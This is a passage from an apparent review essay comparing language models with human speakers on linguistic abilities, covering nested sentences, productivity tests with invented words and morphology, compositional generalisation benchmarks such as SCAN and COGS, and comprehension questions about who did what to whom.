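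When people fail on sentences nested to depth 2, linguists don't conclude that they lack the rule for nesting. Ziv and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't extend to models, because they see no reason to think extra time or working memory would change how a model handles nested sentences.

CenterBench provides such a reason, because at depth 6 Claude's accuracy on easy questions about implausible sentences rose from 43% to 92% when it could write out intermediate steps. Lampinen also found that a few simple sentences removed most of the errors without changing the network. In both cases the model already had what it needed to answer correctly, but the original test did not show this. Difficulty also increases gradually for the models, a pattern that Ziv and colleagues count as evidence of a performance limit in people.

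Models can hardly have the same limit as people, though, because people lose track of the first noun, whereas a transformer can draw directly on every earlier word. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that this design may give transformers an advantage with hierarchical structure. Lappin cites a similar argument by Oh and Linzen that models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have such good access to the preceding text.

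A more likely limit is the amount of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of sequential steps before producing each token. Petty and colleagues cite mathematical results suggesting that this is not enough to check strings against arbitrary context-free grammars, unless the model writes intermediate steps whose number grows with the problem. If so, a model that answers without writing these steps should fail at some depth, whatever it has learned.

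Any failure can be blamed on "performance", so that explanation is useful only if it predicts when the failure will go away. It predicts that people can handle nested sentences when they have a pencil and enough time. The same prediction has held up fairly well so far for models reading nested English.

This explanation has held up less well for the invented grammars. The models in *RELIC* had room for many more steps than they used, so lack of space can't explain their errors. Dong and colleagues did find that longer reasoning and repeated attempts improved results, with no clear limit, but they consider the computation required prohibitive. Petty and colleagues suggest telling models explicitly which method to use, but leave that experiment to future work. If accuracy on long strings then rose sharply, the failures would look like those of a person who abandons a tedious calculation halfway.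 If it didn't, there would be little reason to credit those models with a general ability to apply recursive rules.

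## Productivity: applying patterns to new words

English speakers who hear that a shop sells "blorks" will assume that one of them is a "blork", because they know the pattern from other words. Linguists call a pattern productive if speakers apply it to words or combinations that are new to them.

A pattern can be common without being productive. The "-th" in "warmth", "growth" and "depth" occurs in common words, but hardly anyone makes new nouns with it, whereas people can add "-ness" to almost any adjective. Speakers can also memorise common forms, as they must with "went", so a correct form is good evidence of productivity only if the speaker can't have memorised it. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) measures a pattern's productivity by how well a learning program predicts words left out of its training.

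### The wug test

The psychologist Jean Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), ruled out memorisation by inventing words. She showed children a drawing of a bird-like animal she called a "wug", then showed them another and let them finish the sentence "There are two …". A child may have memorised "witches", but one who says that two of a thing called a "gutch" are "gutches" must know the pattern. Children's mistakes are similar evidence. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) describes how English-speaking children first say "broke", then "breaked", and later "broke" again. They are unlikely to have copied "breaked" from adults.

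Invented words are harder to use with language models than with children. A child hears "wug" as a string of sounds. A model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, probably has no entry for "wug" and cuts it into pieces such as "w" and "ug". Each piece enters the network as a list of numbers that doesn't explicitly represent its letters or sound. Some pieces may also be familiar, so a new word can contain most of a known one, as "rospital" contains most of "hospital".

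### Plurals in four languages

In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025) ran a wug test in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. They made up 30 nouns for each language by changing a consonant in a real word, as in "bocket" and "rospital". Forty native speakers of each language typed the plurals, and six models did the same task.

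People gave the expected plural 84.8% of the time in English, 90.9% in Catalan, 94.8% in Greek and 95.7% in Spanish. ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish, and Mistral also scored 100% in English. The sixth model, BERT, failed almost completely in every language, probably because it fills a blank with a single token and "bockets" takes more than one. With BERT excluded, the models did better than people in English and did not differ reliably from them in the other three languages.

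The English result is weak evidence about whether people or models know the plural better. Some participants mistyped the word, wrote "computer" for "fomputer", or answered "yes". The answer key also counted "sungi" as a wrong plural of "sungus", though it follows the pattern of "fungus" and "fungi".

Pantelidou and colleagues then found that, overall, the size of a language's speaker community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. They used the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of training text. Their complexity score reflects how many distinctions a language must mark and how much it uses endings and prefixes to do so. Spanish and Catalan have almost the same complexity score, but the models did much worse in Catalan, which has about 8 million speakers compared with about 488 million for Spanish. The models also scored higher in Greek than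 in Catalan, even though Greek is the most complex of the four languages.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether a language's complexity predicts how accurately models inflect new words. In 2023, Leonie Weissweiler and colleagues found that ChatGPT-3.5 formed plurals better in German than in English, although German plurals are much less regular and English has far more training text. A 2024 study of six languages found that complexity did predict accuracy. A study of four languages can't settle the question, because it provides only four values of each predictor. Some of the models' Catalan errors were spelling errors that Catalan speakers made too, such as "fronjes" for "fronges".

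### Rule or analogy

A correct plural doesn't show how the model produced it. Speakers may learn a rule, such as "add -s", that applies to any noun. Or they may compare the new word with words they remember and treat it like the most similar ones, so "bocket" becomes "bockets" because "pocket" becomes "pockets". Researchers have argued over these two accounts since at least 1986, when David Rumelhart and colleagues published neural-network models of the English past tense. Both accounts predict the same answers for regular patterns, so a test to distinguish them needs a pattern that varies.

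In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, turns adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" ("availability") and those in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), but those in "-ive" and "-ous" can take either. The team generated 50 invented adjectives for each ending, such as "friquish" and "cormasive", and checked that neither the adjectives nor their possible nouns occurred in GPT-J's training text. To see which noun the model preferred, they added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each.

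They also trained two simpler programs on adjectives and nouns from the same text. One infers rules and applies the most reliable rule that fits. The other stores all the words and chooses the ending whose words are most similar to the new one in total. Each program came in two versions, which counted every distinct word once or counted every occurrence. The invented adjective "pepulative" shows how the answers can differ:

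| Who or what decides | Basis for the choice | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| Rule program, both versions | "-ity" is the most reliable ending after "-tive" | pepulativity |
| Analogy program, distinct words | Among similar adjectives, more take "-ity" (88 in "-lative", against 27 with "-ness") | pepulativity |
| Analogy program, occurrences | Some of the closest words have very common "-ness" nouns ("manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times, "manipulativity" 26) | pepulativeness |
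| GPT-J | | pepulativeness |

The analogy program that counted occurrences matched GPT-J best. It made the same choice as GPT-J for 69% of the "-ive" adjectives and 70% of the "-ous" ones, compared with 66% of each for the best rule program. These leads are small, given that guessing would match about 50% of the time, and the "-ive" lead was not statistically reliable.

Hofmann and colleagues also argue from real words. If GPT-J formed regular nouns by rule, it should be as confident about rare nouns as common ones, because it would build both the same way. But it was more confident about the common ones for every ending, even "-ish" and "-less". The team's conclusion that it uses no rules here goes a little too far. The result shows that GPT-J has stored many regular nouns, but a model could store the nouns it has seen and still use a rule for new ones. Better evidence against a strict rule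 is that, with one of the twelve prompts tested, GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity", whose ending a rule for "-ish" would never produce.

The team then asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the nouns. The table gives how often each program or model chose the noun that most of the speakers preferred:

| Ending of the adjective | Analogy program, distinct words | GPT-J | GPT-4 |
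|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 89% | 96% |
| -ish | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| -ive | 76% | 63% | 44% |
| -ous | 64% | 50% | 40% |

People seem to generalise from the number of different words that show a pattern, so meeting "manipulativeness" a thousand times has little more effect than meeting it once. GPT-J and GPT-4 give much more weight to the repetitions. GPT-4, the newer and stronger model, was further from people on both variable endings. There is no correct answer for "pepulative", so the difference makes the models less human-like but has no bearing on whether they are human-level. Some of the difference may arise because all 22 speakers had been to college, while much of GPT-J's training text is informal writing from the web.

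*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues that researchers rely too much on testing whether models follow rules, because people often depart from rules themselves. The results for nouns formed from "-ive" and "-ous" adjectives support this, since the program that best predicted people's choices had no rules. A model that generalises by analogy may therefore be doing what people do, although GPT-J differs from people in the kind of word frequency that affects its choices.

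### "A" or "an"

Other choices depend on a single property. English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, whatever the spelling ("an hour", "a university"). In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three small post-trained models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, get this right without ever having heard English.

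Kim and Lee trained a linear classifier on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network, to separate tokens that take "a" from tokens that take "an". They trained it on about 9,000 tokens whose spelling agrees with their sound, like "banana" and "apple", and tested it only on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". A classifier that went by the first letter would have got every exception wrong, but theirs was right on 41 of 41 in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. When they removed the direction that the classifier had found, a new classifier did no better than chance, so the information seems to lie along one direction.

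To avoid the problem with tokenisers, they invented tokens instead of words. They drew 500 random embeddings that resembled real ones and varied only their position along the direction. The models then had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …", with the invented token as the noun. Chinese has no equivalent of the choice between "a" and "an", and the token was new to the models, so they had nothing to copy. As the token moved along the direction, the models switched from "a" to "an".

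A model has to choose the article before it writes the noun, so Kim and Lee also looked for signs that it plans ahead. They could predict the noun from the hidden state just before the article, getting it within five guesses about 90% of the time in the best layers. Changing that state along the matching direction made the models swap "a" for "an", or the reverse, in 84% to 90% of cases. Invented tokens also had the expected effect in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French, which have similar choices.

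This is closer to a rule than anything Hofmann and colleagues found, because one property largely decides the choice between "a" and "an" for tokens the model has never seen. Kim and Lee don't claim that the models apply a symbolic rule. The direction may not represent sound either, since they labelled tokens by whether they follow "a" or "an" in Wikipedia. It might simply mean "takes 'an'". When they asked the models whether an invented token began with a vowel sound, moving the token along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers, whereas an English speaker who says "an hour" can also report that "hour" begins with a vowel sound.

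### A Spanish pattern without a reason

Some patterns have no basis in sound or meaning. The Spanish verb "poner" ("to put") has the stem "pong-" in all its present subjunctive forms and in just one form of the indicative:

| | Indicative | Subjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| I | pongo | ponga |
| you (singular) | pones | pongas |
| he or she | pone | ponga |

About 7% of Spanish verbs follow this pattern. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026) trained five kinds of small transformer to produce a Spanish verb form, given two other forms of the verb and grammatical labels. In the most realistic setting, where one training verb in ten followed the pattern, four of the five learned which forms belong together and applied this to real verbs left out of training. The three most accurate models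 were designed to ignore the order of the labels.

The team then gave the models 15 invented verbs that Andrew Nevins and colleagues had used with 107 native Spanish speakers in 2015. The speakers also saw two forms and produced a third. The results show how often people and models used the expected stem:

| | "I" form of the indicative | Subjunctive forms |
|---|---|---|
| 107 speakers | 37% | 27–29% |
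| Three models that ignore label order | 0–4% | 79–88% |
| Two other models | about 50% | about 50% |

All five models were more accurate overall than people (43% to 49%, against 33%), but none matched people's choices. People were most willing to extend the unusual stem to the "I" form. The three models that were best on real verbs extended it to the subjunctive but almost never to the "I" form, whose inclusion makes the pattern odd.

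The invented verbs switch between consonants in ways that no Spanish verb does, such as "bus-" and "but-", so the models' errors may come from the consonants rather than the pattern. The human standard is also uncertain, since Nevins and colleagues argue that speakers don't really know this pattern, while a 2024 study found that Italian speakers are sensitive to a similar one. If Nevins and colleagues are right, a model that extends the pattern has learned more than people do. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) draws that contrast for the same Spanish pattern.

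### "A beautiful five days"

Phrases can be productive too. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", with a singular article before a plural noun. A learner who had memorised only that phrase would not know that "a beautiful four days" is also fine, and a learner who knew both might still not accept "an astonishing 200 pages". Usage-based linguists call a pattern like this, which pairs a form with a meaning, a construction.

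Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether a model needs to see the construction at all. They trained small transformers on 100 million words or pieces of words, roughly the scale of what people encounter. The construction appeared in 2,448 of the 11.5 million sentences and other utterances. They then trained the same kind of model on the text without those examples. To pass a test item, a model had to score a phrase like "a whopping ninety pages" above all four damaged versions:

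- a ninety whopping pages
- whopping ninety pages
- a ninety pages
- a whopping pages

Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time, and models that counted sequences of two or four words scored 0%. Models trained on the full text succeeded 70% of the time, and models that had never seen the construction succeeded 47% of the time. Like people, these models also disfavoured phrases such as "a blue five pencils", even without having seen the construction.

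Misra and Mahowald traced this ability to more common phrases related to the construction. "A few days" also has "a" before a plural, and "five miles is a long way" uses a plural as a singular. When they removed such phrases along with the construction itself, the models found new examples much less acceptable. Removing a large random portion of the text had less effect. The search may have missed a few examples of the construction, but adding 300 deliberately scrambled ones to simulate this hardly changed the results.

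Models that saw many different adjectives and nouns in the construction also usually extended it more readily than models that saw a few repeated. People are thought to generalise this way, whereas GPT-J relied on repetition. The reason for this difference is unclear because one study is about word endings and the other about phrases, and the models differ greatly in size and training.

Misra and Mahowald tested only form. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested both form and interpretation in 36 models, using "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". After "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", a model that understands the construction should rate the tiny rock as more likely to be the easier one to lift. A model could get this right from world knowledge alone, so the team measured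 how much "let alone" raised the probability compared with "or".

Even the smallest models did well on tests of the form of "let alone", such as whether "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is odd. Most models below about 400 million parameters scored at chance on its meaning, as did all the models trained on a human-scale amount of text. A few larger models were right more than 90% of the time. Scivetti and colleagues caution that their tests of form and meaning draw on different parts of the grammar, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the tests.

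### Holding back

Speakers also have to know which words a pattern excludes. "The sleeping cat" is fine, but phrases like "the asleep cat" and "the afraid child" sound wrong, even though speakers can say "the cat that was asleep". One explanation is statistical preemption, in which speakers keep hearing "the cat that was asleep" where they might have expected "the asleep cat" and infer that English avoids the shorter phrase.

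Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested whether models extend this restraint to invented adjectives such as "asneld". They compared them with people in a 2011 experiment by Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg. The percentages show how often each put the adjective before the noun:

| | Real, like "asleep" | Real, like "sleeping" | Invented, like "asneld" | Invented, like "blelming" |
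|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |

People were less willing to say "the asneld cat" than "the blelming cat". GPT-5.4 leaned slightly the other way, by four items out of 40, and GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. Yet when asked directly, the models could tell the two kinds of invented adjective apart nearly every time. The comparison isn't exact, because people produced their own phrases while the models chose between written ones, but this is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4's strong preference disappeared with invented words.

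Bonial and colleagues suggest that models learn poorly from the absence of a phrase because their training rewards them for predicting words that do occur. This can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5.4 avoids "the asleep cat". It has evidently learned the restriction for adjectives it knows but doesn't extend it to new ones.

The models did better at extending a word's meaning. After reading several sentences that presented a "glempkit" as a container, they had to choose between "he sipped the glempkit", which makes sense if he drank what was in it, and a sentence in which someone chipped an invented liquid. GPT-5.4 chose the sipping sentence 75% of the time and Qwen3-32B 85%, while several smaller models scored close to chance. People chose it 94% of the time, but only two were tested.

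The results for verbs fall in between. "She sold her sister the car" is fine, but "she pulled her sister the trailer" is odd, and most speakers would say "pulled the trailer to her sister". With invented verbs that the context presented as selling or giving, GPT-5.4 chose the "her sister the car" order 32.5% of the time, compared with 20% for verbs of pulling or carrying. GPT-4o mini showed a larger difference, 35% against 12.5%. Bonial and colleagues suggest that models extend this restriction more easily because it follows from the verb's meaning. They had no human judgments of the same sentences, so the figures don't show whether people would apply the restriction more strictly.

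## Composition: new combinations of known parts

Most sentences in a large collection of text occur there only once, so readers constantly meet combinations of words that are new to them. They can usually understand these combinations because the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how the grammar combines them. Linguists call this the principle of compositionality. Idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions.

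Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. It comes in several kinds:

| Kind | A learner who has mastered | should also manage |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
| New pairings of known words | "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" | "jump twice" |
| Known phrases in new positions | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the plate burned |
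| Greater length | Short commands | Longer commands made of the same parts |

Many researchers also use "systematicity" for new pairings of words.

### The argument from systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used systematicity to argue against neural networks as a theory of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without having any idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never like that. The argument goes as follows:

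- Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can understand "the girl loves John", and nobody has a "punctate" mind that holds only a scattering of unrelated thoughts.
- A symbolic system explains this by its design. It represents the sentence as a structure with parts, such as loves(John, the girl), so it already has everything it needs for loves(the girl, John).
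- A neural network may handle both sentences, but nothing in its design rules out a network that handles only one.
- Networks are therefore not enough as a theory of the mind. At best, they describe how the brain implements a symbolic system.

People are less systematic than this suggests. In their review of the debate, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that people let their knowledge of the world interfere with logic. For example, someone may accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, but immediately reject the same reasoning when it implies that dogs are flowers. This doesn't undermine the original example, though, because a speaker who understood only one of the two sentences about John would still be very strange.

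Symbolic systems can have gaps too, since a programmer could add a rule that allows only John as the subject of "loves". Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, accept this but argue that such a rule is an extra complication that needs justifying. A network can have a gap without any extra rule.

The claim about networks concerned designs in which a single unit could stand for a whole thought, so the units for the two sentences about John had nothing in common. Paul Smolensky replied with a network that combines a representation of each word with a representation of its role, though he agreed that systematicity is automatic in a symbolic system and takes ingenuity to achieve in a network. In a transformer, the information at one position can direct the model to another position, which Griffiths and colleagues compare to looking up an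 address in a computer's memory. They acknowledge that new designs alone did not solve the problem, because networks trained on perfectly systematic data still generalised unsystematically.

Griffiths and colleagues also reject the conclusion. They propose that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind solves, while networks describe how the mind solves it. This reply has to answer a dilemma set out in *Systematicity redux*. If networks can't explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system, they are no alternative to one.

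Much of the dispute is about whether the explanation has to come from a system's design or can come from its training. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with only four sentences: "John loves John", "John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A program could store them as a list and behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and never just three. On this view, no test score can provide that explanation, although a bad score can show that a network doesn't even behave systematically.

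### Learning to jump twice

For years the scores were bad. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. Take "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
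2. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" means that the second half of the command comes first, so the answer is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on some of the commands and tested them on others. These are the scores of the best network in each test:

| What the test commands had in common | Correct |
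|---|---|
| Nothing (a random fifth of all commands) | 99.8% |
| 24 to 48 actions, after training on 22 at most | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" in combinations, after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| "Jump" in combinations, after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

The training data included "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command, so it had many examples of what "twice" does. "Turn left" was easier than "jump" because the action LTURN also occurs in commands like "walk left". Even with "turn left", one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

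Some failures on long commands happened because the network stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Accuracy on "jump" improved gradually with more examples. After seeing 8 different combinations that contained "jump", a network got 38% of the others right, and after 32 it got 88%. A learner that had found the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb.

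Lake and Baroni suspected that people would find SCAN easy, but did not test them. People also have an advantage because they know thousands of verbs and have good reason to expect a new one to behave like the rest, while SCAN has only four verbs of this kind. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, added invented verbs to the training commands while keeping the amount of text about the same. In one comparison, small transformers got 3% of the "jump" commands right with 10 extra verbs and 93% with 90. The early failures were therefore partly due to the lack of variety in the training data.

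### Known phrases in new positions

In COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" marks the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) reports that transformers originally scored 96–99% on combinations like those in training and 16–35% on new ones.

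Most of COGS tests known words in new positions. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training and becomes an object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". Transformers can learn to do this fairly well, but they typically score 0% when phrases like "the cake on the plate", which are always objects in training, become subjects in test sentences such as "The pizza in the oven burned".

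Some of this is explained by the format of the formulas, which number each thing by its word's position in the sentence. As a result, the training data never attaches "on the plate" to a thing with a low number. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues varied the positions by reordering words and adding fillers like "um". This raised the score from 0% to 20.5%.

Moisio and colleagues thought that variety mattered more. They trained small transformers on COGS and added other ways of building a noun phrase, but never put a phrase like "the pizza in the oven" in subject position. Each row of the table includes the additions above it:

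| Added to the training sentences | Correct on phrases like "the pizza in the oven" as subjects |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone" as a subject | 6.2% |
| "A cat chasing a mouse" as an object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

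Scores varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points, so the size of each step is uncertain, but the trend is clear. Verb tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, made no clear difference, as the team predicted.

This result bears on an older complaint that the test is unfair because the training sentences don't contain enough information to solve it. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand long, unfamiliar subjects, such as a clause about a hedgehog that ate a cake and fell asleep in its burrow. People do, but they have already met an enormous variety of subjects, and variety is what helped the transformers.

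### Practice at composing

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to train systematicity directly. They invented small languages whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles:

| Instruction | Output | What the new word does |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | Names a colour |
| wif | green | Names a colour |
| lug | blue | Names a colour |
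| dax fep | red red red | "Fep" repeats the colour three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it |

"Wif blicket dax kiki lug" therefore gives blue, then green red green.

The network, a transformer with only 1.4 million parameters, trained on 100,000 tasks of this kind, each with its own words and rules. In each task, it received some examples and had to carry out new instructions. This is called meta-learning, because the network practises learning. Its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out an unfamiliar language from the examples in its input. Twenty-five people also saw 14 examples and then responded to 10 new instructions.

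| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors on "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The human scores are direct evidence that people are not perfectly systematic. The examples stayed on the screen, so memory can't explain the errors, and Lake and Baroni had already excluded five participants who failed attention checks. In another experiment, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without seeing any examples. Seventeen gave each word its own colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. People seem to bring such preferences to a new language, and these cause errors when a word like "kiki" reverses the order.

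The network's match with people is less impressive than it looks, because its training answers included these kinds of errors at about the rate people had made them. Its accuracy is more interesting, since the best of ten training runs made no errors when the network always gave its most probable answer.

Lake and Baroni also applied the method to SCAN and COGS. The error rate fell from 99.27% for an ordinary transformer to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" commands, and from 6.08% to 0.87% on COGS sentences that put known words in new positions. But the network got every item wrong on SCAN's longer commands and on COGS's new sentence structures.

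Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) report in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that 179 of the 200 invented languages in the test had a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if we ignore which word stands for which colour or rule. They also found languages on which the network did badly. On the worst, it got only 41% correct and kept treating a word for "twice" as if it meant "three times". Only one example contained that word, and it also contained the word for "three times", so the clue was easy to miss. These worst cases are weak evidence of typical performance, but they show that the network's systematicity has gaps.

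The rules in training never produced more than eight circles, so the network could practise "repeat five times" but not "repeat nine times". Goodale and Mascarenhas found that it struggled with rules even slightly different from those it had practised. Lake and Baroni accept that their method does not extend to tasks outside the range of the training tasks. Their network therefore behaves systematically, with some lapses, within one family of small languages. Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded an explanation of why minds without systematicity don't exist, and the network doesn't provide one unless practice counts.

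### Longer sentences

Networks that learn from scratch still have difficulty with length. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that transformers trained on SCAN still fail on longer commands, while a system that is given the grammar's rules as input scores 99.6% on the full set. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that several specialised methods are nearly perfect on SCAN and COGS but need extra training data or redesigned networks that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

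Word order also affects how well models cope with length. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, created 96 artificial languages with mostly English words. The languages differ in the order of subject, verb and object, and in smaller choices such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The team trained small networks on sentences of 3 to 8 words and tested them on sentences of up to 20. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure is better. These are the averages for sentences of 11 to 20 words:

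| Order | Estimated share of the world's languages | Simple recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object–verb | 54% | 91.8 | 131.9 |
| Subject–verb–object (English) | 23% | 93.2 | 160.7 |
| Verb–subject–object | 12% | 109.0 | 180.9 |
| Verb–object–subject | 5% | 114.2 | 207.5 |
| Object–subject–verb | 4% | 94.6 | 141.5 |
| Object–verb–subject | 1% | 118.0 | 205.5 |

On short sentences, the word orders hardly differed in difficulty. On long ones, common orders tended to be easier to predict, although the rare object–subject–verb order was also easy. Across all 96 languages, the correlation between how common an order is and its perplexity was −0.43 for simple recurrent networks and −0.33 for LSTMs. For transformers, the correlation was clear only on short sentences.

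El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that common word orders suit a limited memory, since simple recurrent networks have the least access to earlier words and transformers have the most. If so, transformers, which underlie today's language models, are the least human-like of the three designs in this respect. The evidence is modest because the artificial languages have no tenses or agreement, and the pattern disappeared in sentences with one relative clause inside another.

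### Large models and familiar material

Griffiths and colleagues consider the evidence for compositionality stronger in large language models than in small networks trained from scratch. Some of it is anecdotal, such as a model writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. More systematic evidence comes from GPT-2, where about 67% of generated sentences had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in the training text. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which pretrained models easily handled the COGS sentences that transformers trained from scratch fail on.

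Large models still have lapses in systematicity. In 2023, Lake and Baroni concluded from preliminary experiments that systematicity was at least an open question for GPT-4. Griffiths and colleagues report that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can alter how a model responds to a dangerous request. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not reason step by step, it also behaved unsystematically, relying on plausibility in nested sentences.

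SCAN and COGS can't show whether these models can combine known parts in new ways. SCAN has been public since 2017, so a large model may have seen its commands in training. Even a model that wasn't trained on SCAN has seen "jump twice" and many similar phrases in other text, so researchers can't test how it would use "jump" if it had seen the word only on its own. COGS has a similar problem, because English text is full of subjects like "the pizza in the oven".

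A high score from such a model shows that it has learned what "twice" and "in the oven" contribute to a sentence. That meets the human-level standard, because people have also encountered these phrases many times. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out the combinations from their parts. Moisio and colleagues expect transformers trained on real text to handle new structures about as well as new words, because real text is so varied, but their experiments used only small artificial datasets.

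Researchers can test whether a network combines known parts in new ways by controlling everything it reads, which limits them to small networks, or by giving a large model words and rules it is unlikely to have encountered. Griffiths and colleagues call for tasks of the second kind, with people and models tested on an equal footing. Lake and Baroni's coloured-circle task is a good starting point, since researchers can invent a new language for each run. They would need to change the rules as well as the words, because a model may have learned common operations such as repeating and reversing from thousands of other tasks.

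## Comprehension: recovering who did what to whom

"The dog bit the mailman" and "The mailman bit the dog" contain the same words, but readers know from the word order who was bitten. In the narrow sense, comprehension means recovering the meaning that grammar assigns to a sentence, which in simple cases is who did what to whom.

People often take something other than its literal meaning from a sentence. By the rules of English, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that you can ignore any head injury, but most readers think it tells them to take head injuries seriously, because they rely on what they know about the world. Someone who hears that Molly kissed Donna may also infer that Donna kissed her back, which is fairly likely but not part of what the sentence means. An experimenter has to decide whether to count such answers as errors, and much of the dispute about models'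 comprehension depends on that decision.

### Forty questions about kissing and deceiving

Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, asked seven models and 400 people 40 questions about short texts. Critics of their earlier work on grammaticality judgments had objected that models may not be good at judging sentences, so this time they asked only about meaning. The texts use common verbs and name three or five people:

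| Text | Question, after "In this context" | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary. | did Mary deceive Lucy? | Yes |
| Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck. | was Franck read to? | Yes |
| Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly. | was Molly kissed? | No |
| Bob kissed Donna and Barbara kissed Peter. Donna was hugged by Alice. | was Alice hugged? | No |

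Each model got every question six times, three with an instruction to answer in one word and three without it. Each person answered 20 of the questions, three times each.

In tests run between December 2023 and February 2024, people were right about 90% of the time, GPT-4 83%, and the open models Llama 2 and Falcon 66%. Mixtral did no better than guessing, and Google's Bard did worse.

Dentella and colleagues also measured stability, the share of questions on which all three answers agreed. Three random yes-or-no answers would agree a quarter of the time. Falcon's answers agreed on 83% of the questions, Gemini's on 80% and Bard's on 66%, while people almost never changed their answers. But Gemini often gave the same wrong answer all three times.

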